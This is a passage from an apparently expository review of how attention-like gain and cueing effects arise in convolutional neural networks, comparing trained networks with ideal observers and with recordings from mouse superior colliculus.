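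Lindsay and Miller applied gain in one layer and recorded activity in the others to find out what a researcher would see. They borrowed a test that neuroscientists had used on monkeys. They showed the network each orientation and divided each channel's activity with attention to that orientation by its activity without attention. They then ordered each channel's ratios from its most preferred orientation to its least preferred. If attention follows tuning, the ratios should start above 1 and fall.

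Tuning-based gain produced this pattern in the layer that received it, as the formula guarantees, but the pattern faded in later layers. Gradient-based gain produced little of the pattern in the layer that received it, but the pattern was clear in the final layer. Someone who recorded only the final layer would have concluded that attention was following tuning there, when it had actually followed gradients several layers earlier.

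The recordings could also have supported a rival theory, feature matching, in which a neuron's activity rises whenever the stimulus matches what the animal is attending to, even if the neuron prefers something else. Some channels behaved this way just one layer after the one where Lindsay and Miller had applied tuning-based gain.

With access to every layer, the gain is easy to recover by computing the ratio of each unit's activation with the gain to its activation without it. The gain can't affect earlier layers in a feedforward network, so the first layer with ratios other than 1 is the one that received it, and the ratios there are the gains. But this requires recordings of the same image with and without the gain, because if the gain is always present, no measurement could distinguish it from proportionally larger incoming weights and bias.

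Lindsay and Miller also tried a measure that takes the output into account. They averaged the activity in a layer over all images that a detector classified as containing its orientation, then checked whether attention moved the activity for other images closer to the direction of that average. This measure predicted changes in the detection rate better than the tuning-based measure did, especially in early layers.

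One proposed experiment in real brains compares two tasks that use the same cue. In one, the animal reports whether a given orientation is present, and in the other, the colour of the pattern with that orientation. The cue should change each neuron's activity in the same way in both tasks if attention follows tuning, but differently if it follows gradients, because the gradients for the two tasks were uncorrelated or slightly opposed in VGG-16.

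### Hits and false alarms

A detector can find more targets simply by saying yes more often. To separate this from real improvement, psychologists convert the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F to positions on a normal distribution, using the inverse of its cumulative function, Φ⁻¹:

sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

criterion = −½ [ Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F) ]

A detector with 69 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0. One with 84 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms has the same sensitivity, but its criterion is −0.5, which means it has a lower threshold for a yes response.

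In the 2018 experiments, moderate gain in layer 13 produced many more hits and only a few more false alarms for most categories. With stronger gain, false alarms rose so much that overall performance fell. Moderate gain also gave a better trade-off between hits and false alarms than lowering the detector's threshold, so it did more than bias the detector towards reporting a target. In a detector that reports a target whenever x + 2c is greater than 3, the cue contributes only that bias.

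In *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Roads and Love (2020) studied this trade-off in more detail. They added a layer of 512 attention weights to VGG-16, one per channel, after the fourth of its five convolutional blocks. They kept the network's original 1,000 categories and trained only the new weights, which had to be non-negative. They weighted errors on the target category by α and errors on each of the other 999 categories by (1 − α)/999. Every category counts equally at α = 0.001, the target counts as much as all the others combined at α = 0.5, and only the target counts at α = 1.

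The researchers trained 1,000 sets of weights, one for each combination of 200 target categories and five values of α. Both hits and false alarms rose with α on ordinary photographs, on blends of two photographs, and on "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Sensitivity was highest at α = 0.5 for the ordinary and blended images, but at α = 0.999 for the adversarial ones. The best strength evidently depends on the images, which fits poorly with the conclusion that a moderate level of attention is best.

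At α = 0.5, the attention weights gave higher sensitivity than retraining the final layer, which has about 4 million weights. Luo and colleagues suggest that a change in the middle of the network is more flexible because its effects pass through several later layers.

They also show a well-known photograph of a dalmatian in which the dog is hard to see. VGG-16's top guess was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5 per cent. With attention weights for dalmatians, it gave "dalmatian" a probability of 55 per cent. The change could reflect better sensitivity or just a bias towards "dalmatian". Applying the same weights to similar photographs without a dog could show which.

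Learned weights do not give a stable list of attended channels either. The rank correlation between the weights at α = 0.002 and α = 0.5 was 0.62, and between α = 0.5 and α = 0.999 it was 0.63. Correlations of this size allow many channels to change rank, although Luo and colleagues call the emphasised channels largely consistent.

Using the striped patterns, Lindsay and Miller found that amplifying one quadrant of the image (spatial gain) raised sensitivity more, while amplifying channels tuned to an orientation (feature-based gain) lowered the criterion more. This makes sense because feature-based gain shifts the activity for every image towards the attended orientation, even if the image doesn't contain it, whereas spatial gain amplifies whatever is in the chosen quadrant.

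### Gain and receptive-field shifts

Attending to a location makes neurons more active. It also tends to shift their receptive fields towards that location and shrink them. Researchers have proposed both the extra activity and the receptive-field changes as explanations for why attention improves performance. Because the two occur together in the brain, recordings alone can't show which explanation is right.

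Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023), in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, separated gain from receptive field changes in a network. They first tested seven people, who looked for a category such as Ferris wheels in a grid of four briefly flashed photographs. On half the trials, a cue pointed to the only quadrant that could contain the target. People reached a sensitivity of 1 after seeing the grid for 38 milliseconds with the cue, but needed 155 milliseconds without it. Across all durations, the cue multiplied their sensitivity by 1.67.

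Fox and colleagues used CORnet-Z, a network with four convolutional layers designed to correspond to four areas of the primate visual system. They trained a detector on its output for each of 20 categories. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random image with the target than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the network scored 0.71, about as well as people did at 64 milliseconds without a cue.

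To imitate the cue, they multiplied each pixel by

g = 1 + (β − 1) exp( −d² / 2σ² )

where d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the cued quadrant and σ is 56 pixels. With β = 4, the AUC rose to 0.80, an improvement similar to the one in people.

This gain also moved the receptive fields, although no connection had changed. Suppose a unit gives equal weight to two pixels at positions 0 and 10, so its receptive field is centred on 5. If we multiply the pixel at position 10 by 4, the unit becomes four times as sensitive to it, and the centre moves to (0 × 1 + 10 × 4)/5 = 8. The field's standard deviation falls from 5 to 4. In CORnet-Z, receptive fields shifted towards the cued quadrant and shrank near it, and both effects grew from layer to layer.

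Fox and colleagues then built versions of the network with only one of the changes. To shift receptive fields without gain, they reconnected the first layer to different pixels. To change each field's internal structure, they reweighted its filter while keeping the filter's overall strength the same. To shrink fields, they changed the connections between the third and fourth layers. For gain alone, they amplified the whole cued quadrant evenly and processed the four quadrants separately, so that no unit received a mixture of amplified and ordinary input. The table gives the median AUC, with each change matched to a gain of 4:

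| Version of the network | AUC |
|---|---|
| No attention | 0.71 |
| Original gain, with its side effects | 0.80 |
| Shifted receptive fields only | 0.71 |
| Changed structure only, in all layers | 0.69 |
| Changed size only | 0.69 |
| Gain only | 0.78 |
| No gain on the pixels, last layer multiplied by the gain that would have reached it | 0.79 |
| Gain on the pixels, last layer divided by the gain that reached it | 0.72 |

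The receptive field shifts were real and easy to measure, but imposing them without gain did not improve performance. Gain alone produced almost the full improvement, and removing gain at the last layer eliminated almost all of it. A researcher who measured only receptive fields could have found a reliable change that accompanied better performance and mistaken it for the cause.

Gain helped the detectors by selecting information from the cued quadrant. The detectors average each channel over all positions, so if the four photographs produce equal activity, the target supplies a quarter of the total. Multiplying its activity by 4 raises its share to 4/7. When Fox and colleagues instead let the detectors use only the part of the last layer that covered the cued quadrant, performance improved without any gain, and adding gain did not improve it further. The effect of a gain therefore depends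 on how later layers combine the signals, as does the importance of an activation.

Changing the filters disturbs what the network learned in training, which weakens the comparison. Fox and colleagues blame this disturbance for some of the small losses in the table, and it could have hidden a small benefit. They also tested only shifts matched in size to those that gain produced in this network, and they note that larger shifts, or tasks that involve judging positions, might give a different result.

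A gain of 4 is much larger than the increases of 20 to 40 per cent recorded in monkeys. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of competition between units in CORnet-Z. When they raised the first layer's activations to the power of 3.8 and then normalised them, a gain of 1.1 grew to 1.37 after that layer.

Brain scans also suggest that receptive-field shifts are a poor guide to the underlying signal. In *How spatial attention alters visual cortical representation during target anticipation*, attention added a roughly fixed amount to responses near the cued location. A purely additive change wouldn't move receptive fields, but they still shifted towards the cue, perhaps because the change wasn't perfectly additive. *The precision of attention controls attraction of population receptive fields* reports that receptive fields changed position but not significantly in size, whereas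 gain changed both in CORnet-Z. *Dynamic estimation of the attentional field from visual cortical activity* recovered the attended location accurately, but its estimates of the attended area were consistently wider than the cued region.

### Attention modules as perturbations

In networks with explicit attention, the gains are also known, because a module computes them. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, treat such a module as a change to the activations it receives. If F is the list of activations and W the list of attention weights, the module changes F by

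δF = (W − 1) ⊙ F

where ⊙ means multiplying item by item. To measure the effect on the decision, they use the margin M, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest competitor. They compare the actual change in the margin with the change that its gradient predicts:

actual change = M(F + δF) − M(F)

predicted change = Σ (∂M/∂F) × δF

The prediction is exact if no later ReLU switches on or off. For the invented "dog" channel, tuning-based gain raises A by 0.5 and B by 1.2. With gradients of 1 and −1, the predicted change is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which matches the fall from 2 to 1.3. For small changes, tuning-based gain therefore helps only if the products of tuning, activation and gradient add up to a positive number.

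Puhan and Priya tested two modules on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. CBAM learns its weights during training, while SimAM calculates a weight for each unit with a fixed formula. They trained versions of ResNet-18 with a single module at the end of one of the network's four stages. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and the average share of later ReLUs that switched state:

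| Position of the module | SimAM, correlation | SimAM, switched | CBAM, correlation | CBAM, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | −0.16 | 36% | −0.04 | 30% |
| Stage 2 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.68 | 31% |
| Stage 3 | 0.92 | 6% | 0.77 | 21% |
| Stage 4 | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 8% |

The perfect correlations at stage 4 are not very surprising, because the network has almost no nonlinear steps after that point. At stage 1, the gradient's predictions were not useful, and for SimAM they got the direction of the change right for only 35 per cent of images. Yet SimAM at stage 1 gave the highest accuracy of the single-module networks, at 77.99 per cent compared with 76.88 without attention. Such a small difference could be due to chance in training, but a gradient's failure to predict a module's effect doesn't show that the module is useless.

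The comparison itself may also partly explain the low correlations. Puhan and Priya measured the margin without attention by bypassing a module that had been in the network throughout training. Bypassing it at stage 1 gives all the later layers activations unlike any they received in training, much as silencing a unit can. Their analysis covers only CIFAR-100 and two kinds of module, but it is a reason not to use gradients to judge a large gain in an early layer.

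### From an added signal to an unmodified network

These experiments show the effect of adding a gain, but not that an unmodified network uses one. Suppose a network's output is a + b, where a is evidence from a target and b is evidence from a distractor. Doubling a makes the output follow the target more closely, even though the network itself never doubles a. Almost any network that combines useful and irrelevant signals could benefit from having the useful ones amplified.

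The added attention signals also gave the networks information they lacked. VGG-16 receives an image but no instruction to look for a toaster, and CORnet-Z received no cue about which quadrant mattered. In an unmodified network, any attention-like signal has to come from the image. If an added gain fails to help, the network may still control information in another way, for example with an additive gate like h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5).

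Known signals could still be useful for testing the methods in the earlier sections. One could modify a trained network so that a coloured dot in the corner of the image doubles the activations of ten chosen channels, then give the network to researchers who don't know which ten. They could try to find the channels by correlation, contribution scores or activation replacement, then check their answers against the actual ten. A method that missed such a simple signal would be hard to trust, but one that found it might still miss signals that emerge in training, which may be weaker or spread over many units.

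## Training networks on tasks with attention cues

A network can learn to use a cue in the image itself, without an added gain, if researchers train it on a task where the cue predicts the target's location. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues trained convolutional networks on such a task and found a cueing effect, even though the networks had no attention layer, no feedback connections and no built-in limit on resources. In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues analysed every unit in such networks to find out how the cue produces it.

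### The task and the behavioural results

The network classifies noisy images by whether they contain a target, a tilted line that can appear on the left or the right. A box marks one side of each image. Half of the images contain the target, which is inside the box in 80 per cent of those images (valid trials) and on the other side in 20 per cent (invalid trials). Training adjusts the weights to make the yes-or-no answers more accurate, without giving the network explicit information about what the box means. This is a version of the Posner cueing task, which psychologists have used since 1980 to study covert attention, or attending to a place without looking at it.

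In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues also trained networks on two other standard tasks. In visual search, the target appears among distractors, and people become less accurate as the number of distractors grows (the set-size effect). In contextual cueing, some arrangements of distractors recur and predict where the target will be, and people find targets more easily in these familiar arrangements. The networks showed all three effects. *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a thesis on the same work, compares the networks with eighteen people on each task. Both the networks and an ideal observer reproduced the main patterns, but the networks fitted human performance better.

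The effects also appeared with a cue in the centre of the image, with measures of reaction time, and in tasks that required telling two stimuli apart. They didn't change when Srivastava and colleagues made the networks smaller. If the cueing effect came from allocating limited capacity, we would expect it to grow as capacity shrank, so this is evidence against that explanation for these networks. The evidence would be stronger if the smaller networks had clearly been short of capacity, because even a small network may have enough to look for one line in two places.

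The set-size effect doesn't require a limited resource either. If each distractor has a 20 per cent chance of looking like the target, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent with two distractors and 83 per cent with eight. Errors therefore increase even if the observer processes each item as well in a large set as in a small one. Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention*, compared a small trained network and an adapted VGG-16 with older models of search. The networks' set-size effects were similar to those of models with unlimited capacity and smaller than those of models with a capacity limit.

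### The ideal observer's rule

An ideal observer is a model that knows the statistics of a task and makes the best possible decisions from the evidence it receives. For each side of the image, it calculates a likelihood ratio L, which is how probable the evidence there would be with a target, divided by how probable it would be without one. A ratio of 3 favours a target, and a ratio of 1 is neutral. If a target is present, it is on the cued side with probability 0.8, so the ratio for the whole image is

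0.8 × L(cued side) + 0.2 × L(other side)

Half the images contain a target, so the observer should report a target whenever this sum exceeds 1. With a ratio of 3 on the cued side and 1 on the other, the sum is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. If we swap the ratios, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The same evidence for a target therefore counts for less on the uncued side.

The observer would report a target in both of these cases, because both sums exceed 1. The cueing effect appears over many trials, when noise makes the evidence vary. Here is an invented example with three levels of evidence:

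| Evidence on one side | Likelihood ratio | Probability with a target there | Probability without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The sum exceeds 1 if the evidence is strong on the cued side, or if it is neutral on the cued side and strong on the uncued side. The observer therefore detects 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 64 per cent of targets on the cued side and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 32 per cent of targets on the uncued side. False alarms occur on 24 per cent of the images without a target.

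This is a large cueing effect, even though the quality of the evidence is the same on both sides. The cue only changes how much weight the observer gives each side in the decision. It doesn't apply a gain to the sensory evidence, and the observer has no limited resource to divide.

An observer who ignores the cue and gives both sides a weight of 0.5 gets 68 per cent hits on either side and 36 per cent false alarms. So in this example, the cue doesn't help the observer detect more targets, even on the cued side. It helps by reducing false alarms, and overall accuracy rises only slightly, from 66.0 to 66.8 per cent. A difference between valid and invalid trials does not by itself show that a cue improved perception at the cued place.

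In the ideal observer, the cue changes the effect of other evidence, as an attention-like signal does, but at the decision stage. Raising the ratio on the left from 1 to 3 adds 1.6 to the sum when the cue is on the left, but only 0.4 when it is on the right. By contrast, the detector that reports a target whenever x + 2c is greater than 3 just adds a fixed amount for the cue.

A model with a limited resource must also set how much of it goes to each location. According to *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance* (2018), the best way to do this after a cue is unknown.

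Behaviour alone is a poor way to distinguish the two kinds of model. In *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025), a network with explicit attention looked for a change at one of four places. Its cueing effect depended on the cue's reliability, and mostly vanished when the cue was right only 25 per cent of the time. The ideal observer would behave the same way, because with such a cue the change is equally likely at all four places, so it would weight them equally.

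### Measuring tuning with ROC curves

In the 2025 study, Srivastava and colleagues analysed ten separately trained networks, each with about 180,000 units. They compared each unit's activations on different probe images to find out whether it responded to the target, the cue or both.

The standard tool for such comparisons is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose a unit's activations are 5, 3 and 2 on three images with the target, and 4, 1 and 0 on three images with a distractor. We can treat the unit as a detector that signals a target whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, it signals a target on two of the three target images (hits) and one of the three distractor images (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold from above 5 to below 0 traces the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate.

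The area under this curve (AUC) is the measure Fox and colleagues used to score whole detectors, where guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the target image produces the higher activation in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the area is 0.78. An area below 0.5 means the target lowers the unit's activation.

*The Effect of Attention on Contrast Response Functions in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Srivastava and Eckstein, 2024) describes the procedure for a closely related network. The researchers used sets of 1,000 noisy images that contained only a target or only a distractor, on one side and without a cue. They then repeated this with the cue alone, present or absent. They defined a unit's sensitivity as |area − 0.5|, so the unit above scores 0.28, as would a unit with an area of 0.22. Because the absolute value removes the sign of the effect, the sign has to be read from the area itself.

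By my calculation, an untuned unit would score about 0.01 on average in a comparison of 1,000 images with 1,000 others, so fairly small sensitivities can be real. Like other standardised measures of tuning, the score doesn't change when the unit's activations are rescaled, but it can't show whether later layers use the unit.

Probing the target and the cue separately can also miss a unit that responds only when both are present. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(t + c − 1), where t and c are 1 when the target and the cue are present and 0 otherwise. Its output is 0 for the target alone and for the cue alone, so both areas are 0.5 and the unit would appear to have no tuning. To find units like this, researchers also need probe images that combine the target and the cue.

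### From separate to joint tuning

In the early convolutional layers, some units respond to the target and others to the cue, each at its own place in the image. In later layers, single units respond to both, and the cue has more influence on their response to the target. Chapman and Denison report that these units were most common in the first fully connected layer and rare before it.

This order resembles the steps of the ideal observer, which evaluates the cue and the evidence on each side before combining them, but the transitions in the networks were more gradual. Part of the resemblance follows from the architecture. The network that Srivastava and Eckstein describe uses three-by-three filters and two-by-two pooling, so a unit in the third convolutional layer has a receptive field only 18 pixels across and can't combine information from places further apart than that. Units first receive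 input from the whole image in the fully connected layer, so any combination of distant places has to happen there, whatever the network has learned.

### Four mechanisms

A cue could raise a unit's activation equally for targets and distractors, which would not make the two easier to distinguish from that activation. Srivastava and colleagues therefore looked for ways the cue changes a unit's sensitivity to the target, and identified four.

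One method is the ideal observer's, which sums over both locations and gives the cued location more weight. Units that do this are called location-summation units, and they respond to cues and targets on either side.

In opponency, a unit compares the two locations. A location-opponent unit becomes more active when the cue and target appear on one side and less active when they appear on the other. Such a unit might compute ReLU(l − r), where l and r are the evidence on the left and right. A second unit that computes ReLU(r − l) would detect targets on the right. With l = 3 and r = 1, the first unit's activation is 2. If a disturbance adds 2 to both sides, its activation is still 2, whereas the activation of a unit that computes l + r goes from 4 to 8. Canceling disturbances common to both sides is one reason opponency might be useful, though training could have produced it for other reasons.

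Some units combine summation and opponency. For example, a unit may respond to targets on both sides, while a cue on one side excites it and a cue on the other inhibits it.

The remaining mechanism depends on the ReLU's threshold. Suppose a unit's summed input without the cue is −3 for a distractor and −1 for a target. The ReLU turns both into 0, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.5. If the cue adds 4, the inputs become 1 and 3, the ReLU passes both, and the area is 1. The cue lets the unit separate targets from distractors without changing any weight, just as it opens the gate h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5). Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, found this interaction in the last convolutional layer.

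Only the weighted sum has a counterpart in the ideal observer. The list of mechanisms has grown from two in the 2024 conference abstract to three in the thesis and four in 2025. Some of this growth may come from dividing the same units into finer groups.

The networks also contained cue-inhibitory units, which become less active when the cue appears. Inhibition can help in this task. If a cue on the left silences a unit that detects targets on the right, noise on the right is less likely to cause a false alarm, although the network will miss more targets there.

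These findings concern only the tuning of units. Neither the abstract of the 2025 study nor Chapman and Denison's commentary mentions any ablation, so it is unclear how much of the cueing effect depends on each kind of unit.

One could silence the location-opponent units, then separately silence an equal number of other active units, and compare how much each reduces the difference between hit rates on valid and invalid trials. Another good test would be to replace the early cue units' activations with those from an image with the box on the other side. If these units carry the effect, the advantage should reverse even though the input image hasn't changed.

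### The same unit types in mice

Srivastava and colleagues then looked for these response types in recordings from the mouse superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to select places in the visual field, taken from *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022). They found cue-inhibitory, location-summation and location-opponent neurons, as well as the familiar neurons that a cue excites.

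In 2022, Wang and colleagues attributed the cue's effect on firing rates to higher activity for the cued location rather than suppression at the uncued one. Both analyses can be right, since the average activity of many neurons may rise while the activity of some of them falls. Eckstein points out in UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types* that studies of attention tend to focus on excitatory responses, so researchers can easily overlook inhibition.

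One type of unit found in the networks was missing in the mice. These units sum targets over both sides but respond in opposite ways to cues on the two sides. UC Santa Barbara's account suggests that biological constraints might exclude this type. It could also be missing by chance, because far fewer neurons were sampled than the 1.8 million network units. The rarer the type is in the networks, the less surprising its absence in the mice.

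The match with the mice makes the networks a useful source of hypotheses, but the match is weaker evidence that both use the same mechanism. Sorting neurons by whether each side excites or inhibits them yields only a few categories, and several of these would contain some neurons from noise alone. Shuffling the trial labels would show how many neurons of each type to expect by chance.

### Central cues and contrast

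In the box task, the cue surrounds the target, so a unit could learn to recognise a line in a box. In 2024, Srivastava and Eckstein used a different cue, a horizontal line in the centre that pointed left or right with 80 per cent validity. They also varied the contrast of the lines on the two sides. The networks were right on 64 to 75 per cent of new images and showed a cueing effect at most contrasts.

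Neuroscientists distinguish three ways in which attention changes the relation between a neuron's response R and the contrast C. Srivastava and Eckstein used a standard formula to look for them in the network:

R(C) = Rmax × Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ) + Roffset

Attention may increase Rmax (response gain), lower C₅₀, the contrast at which the response reaches half of its range (contrast gain), or increase Roffset (baseline shift). The table shows invented responses for n = 2, starting from Rmax = 10, C₅₀ = 0.25 and no offset:

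| | Contrast 0.0625 | Contrast 0.25 | Contrast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid cue | 0.6 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Response gain (Rmax = 12) | 0.7 | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| Contrast gain (C₅₀ = 0.125) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Baseline shift (Roffset = 2) | 2.6 | 7.0 | 11.4 |

For each unit, they fitted the formula to the invalid trials, then changed one of the three parameters at a time to fit the valid trials and kept the best fit. Baseline shift was the most common type, at 22.8 per cent, followed by response gain at 17.4 per cent and contrast gain at 2.3 per cent. All three types appeared in the fully connected layer. Other units responded less to a target with a valid cue than to one with an invalid cue.

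Units with a baseline shift were the most sensitive to the cue (0.08) and the least sensitive to the target (0.18). Units with response gain showed the opposite pattern (0.05 for the cue and 0.26 for the target). The type of unit matters for finding attention-like signals because a baseline shift adds the same amount at every contrast, so the cue changes the effect of contrast only in the other two types.

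Even so, response gain in a unit doesn't mean that anything in the network multiplies its activation. This network used tanh, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs, instead of ReLU. Adding a constant to the input of a curved function can move it to a steeper or flatter part of the curve, which may look like a gain. The result also shows that a cueing effect can emerge without ReLU, so the threshold mechanism isn't essential.

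### Whether this is attention

Chapman and Denison accept that the networks behave as if they attend, but doubt that the same mechanisms explain most human attention. They think units come to detect the combination of target and box because the two usually appear together during training. On invalid trials the box is away from the target, so these units don't help and performance falls.

They object that learned combinations lack the flexibility of human attention. Someone who learns that their hired car is red can immediately look for red cars, without training. People can also attend to a place without knowing what will appear there, and follow an instruction they received earlier. A unit that detects one combination of cue and target could do none of this on its own.

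Their other objection concerns selectivity. In some experiments, people see a cue, then the stimuli, and then a second cue that shows with certainty which place to judge. People still do better when the first cue pointed to that place. The ideal observer wouldn't, because the second cue changes the weights to 1 and 0. If the likelihood ratio at the relevant place is 3, the result is 3 regardless of the first cue. Chapman and Denison conclude that a network trained on this task would gain nothing from using the first cue either, unless a processing limit forced it to select information early. They add that Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this.

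This objection seems to me the stronger of the two. More varied training could make a network more flexible, but a system that only learns the best decision rule should show no cueing effect in the task with two cues. One possible reply is that people bring habits from everyday life, where early cues usually remain useful. That would preserve the role of learning, but it would also mean that people don't behave optimally in the task itself.

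In UC Santa Barbara's *AI learns to pay covert attention*, Eckstein presents Srivastava and colleagues' claim that the behavioural signs of attention can result from trying to detect the target as well as possible. He argues that researchers therefore need not assume a limited resource or build in an attention mechanism to explain these signs. He notes that crows, archerfish and bees also show them, although these animals lack the brain structures that researchers associate with covert attention in mammals. UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025), the laboratory's own summary, says that much work remains to determine whether this simple form of attention can account for all attentional behaviour in people.

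The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "attention" suggests. Both accept that training alone can produce a cueing effect, so the effect is not proof of a limited resource or a dedicated attention mechanism. Chapman and Denison also allow that learned tuning may explain some results in extensively trained animals and in people familiar with regularities in their surroundings.

### Cues in words

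*A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing* (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) bears on the objection about flexibility. It replaced the box with phrases such as "attend left". A pretrained language model turned each phrase into a list of numbers, which further layers processed and combined with the output of a convolutional network. With two possible target locations and cues that were valid 80 per cent of the time, the hit rate was higher on valid than on invalid trials by 0.102 for people and 0.098 for the model. Direct phrases had larger effects than indirect ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock", in both people and the model.

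In a version with four locations, Skaza and colleagues found differences of 0.347 for eleven people and 0.223 for ten trained models. The effect may be larger with more locations because, under the ideal observer's rule, an 80 per cent cue leaves a weight of only 0.2/3, or 0.067, for each uncued location. A ratio of 3 at one uncued location and 1 everywhere else then gives a sum of 1.13, compared with 1.4 when there are two locations. If the ratio of 3 is at the cued location instead, the sum is 2.6 in both cases. The stimuli also differed slightly between the versions, so the number of locations may not be the whole explanation.

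The difference between people and models was not statistically significant, but with so few participants this is weak evidence that the two behave alike. Skaza and colleagues suggest that people acted as if the cue were right more than 90 per cent of the time, while the models weighted the evidence closer to optimally.

They also found that most units in the convolutional layers had no tuning by their criteria, and that joint tuning to target and cue appeared after the two streams met. For each unit in the last three hidden layers, they subtracted the area under the ROC curve on invalid trials from the area on valid trials. The average size of this difference grew across the layers, from 0.046 to 0.067 to 0.081. Here too, most of the cue's influence came late, but the cue entered the network after the convolutional layers and so could not have affected them.

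The models also responded to cue words absent from their training, including "zenith" and "valley". This is more flexible than detecting a line in a box, since the network can use a new cue without retraining. But the language model had already learned how such words relate to "top" and "bottom", and the rest of the network had trained on hundreds of phrases that predicted a location. The full network still couldn't switch to looking for a red car, and the test doesn't address the objection about selectivity.

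### Learned relevance in mice

If cueing effects depend on learning, the signs of attention in an animal's brain should depend on its training. Wang, Quaia and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, tested this by showing three groups of mice the same sequence of images under different reward rules. A striped patch appeared on one side as the cue, a second patch appeared on the other side, and then the first patch changed orientation. One group viewed the images passively, another learned to associate the stimuli with a reward, and the third had to detect the orientation change to earn the reward.

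They recorded 1,587 neurons and again used the area under the ROC curve. They measured the cue's effect by comparing activity just before the change between trials with the cue on one side and trials with it on the other. This effect was significantly stronger in both trained groups than in the passive group in the deeper layers of the superior colliculus. In the superficial layers, the groups did not differ significantly. Deeper-layer responses to the cue's appearance also depended on training, and the response to the change at the cued place was almost absent in mice for which it had little relevance.

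These results support the view that training creates part of what researchers record as attention. The earlier mouse recordings came from well-trained animals, so if training gives neurons their responses to the cue, the neuron types that Srivastava and colleagues found may reflect the task as much as the normal organisation of the brain.

But learning to value a stimulus differs from learning a combination of cue and target. The group that had learned only about the reward already showed a cue effect in the deeper layers, and did not differ significantly from the mice that had to detect the change. Training may recruit an existing mechanism for selecting locations, as well as create units that respond to particular combinations.
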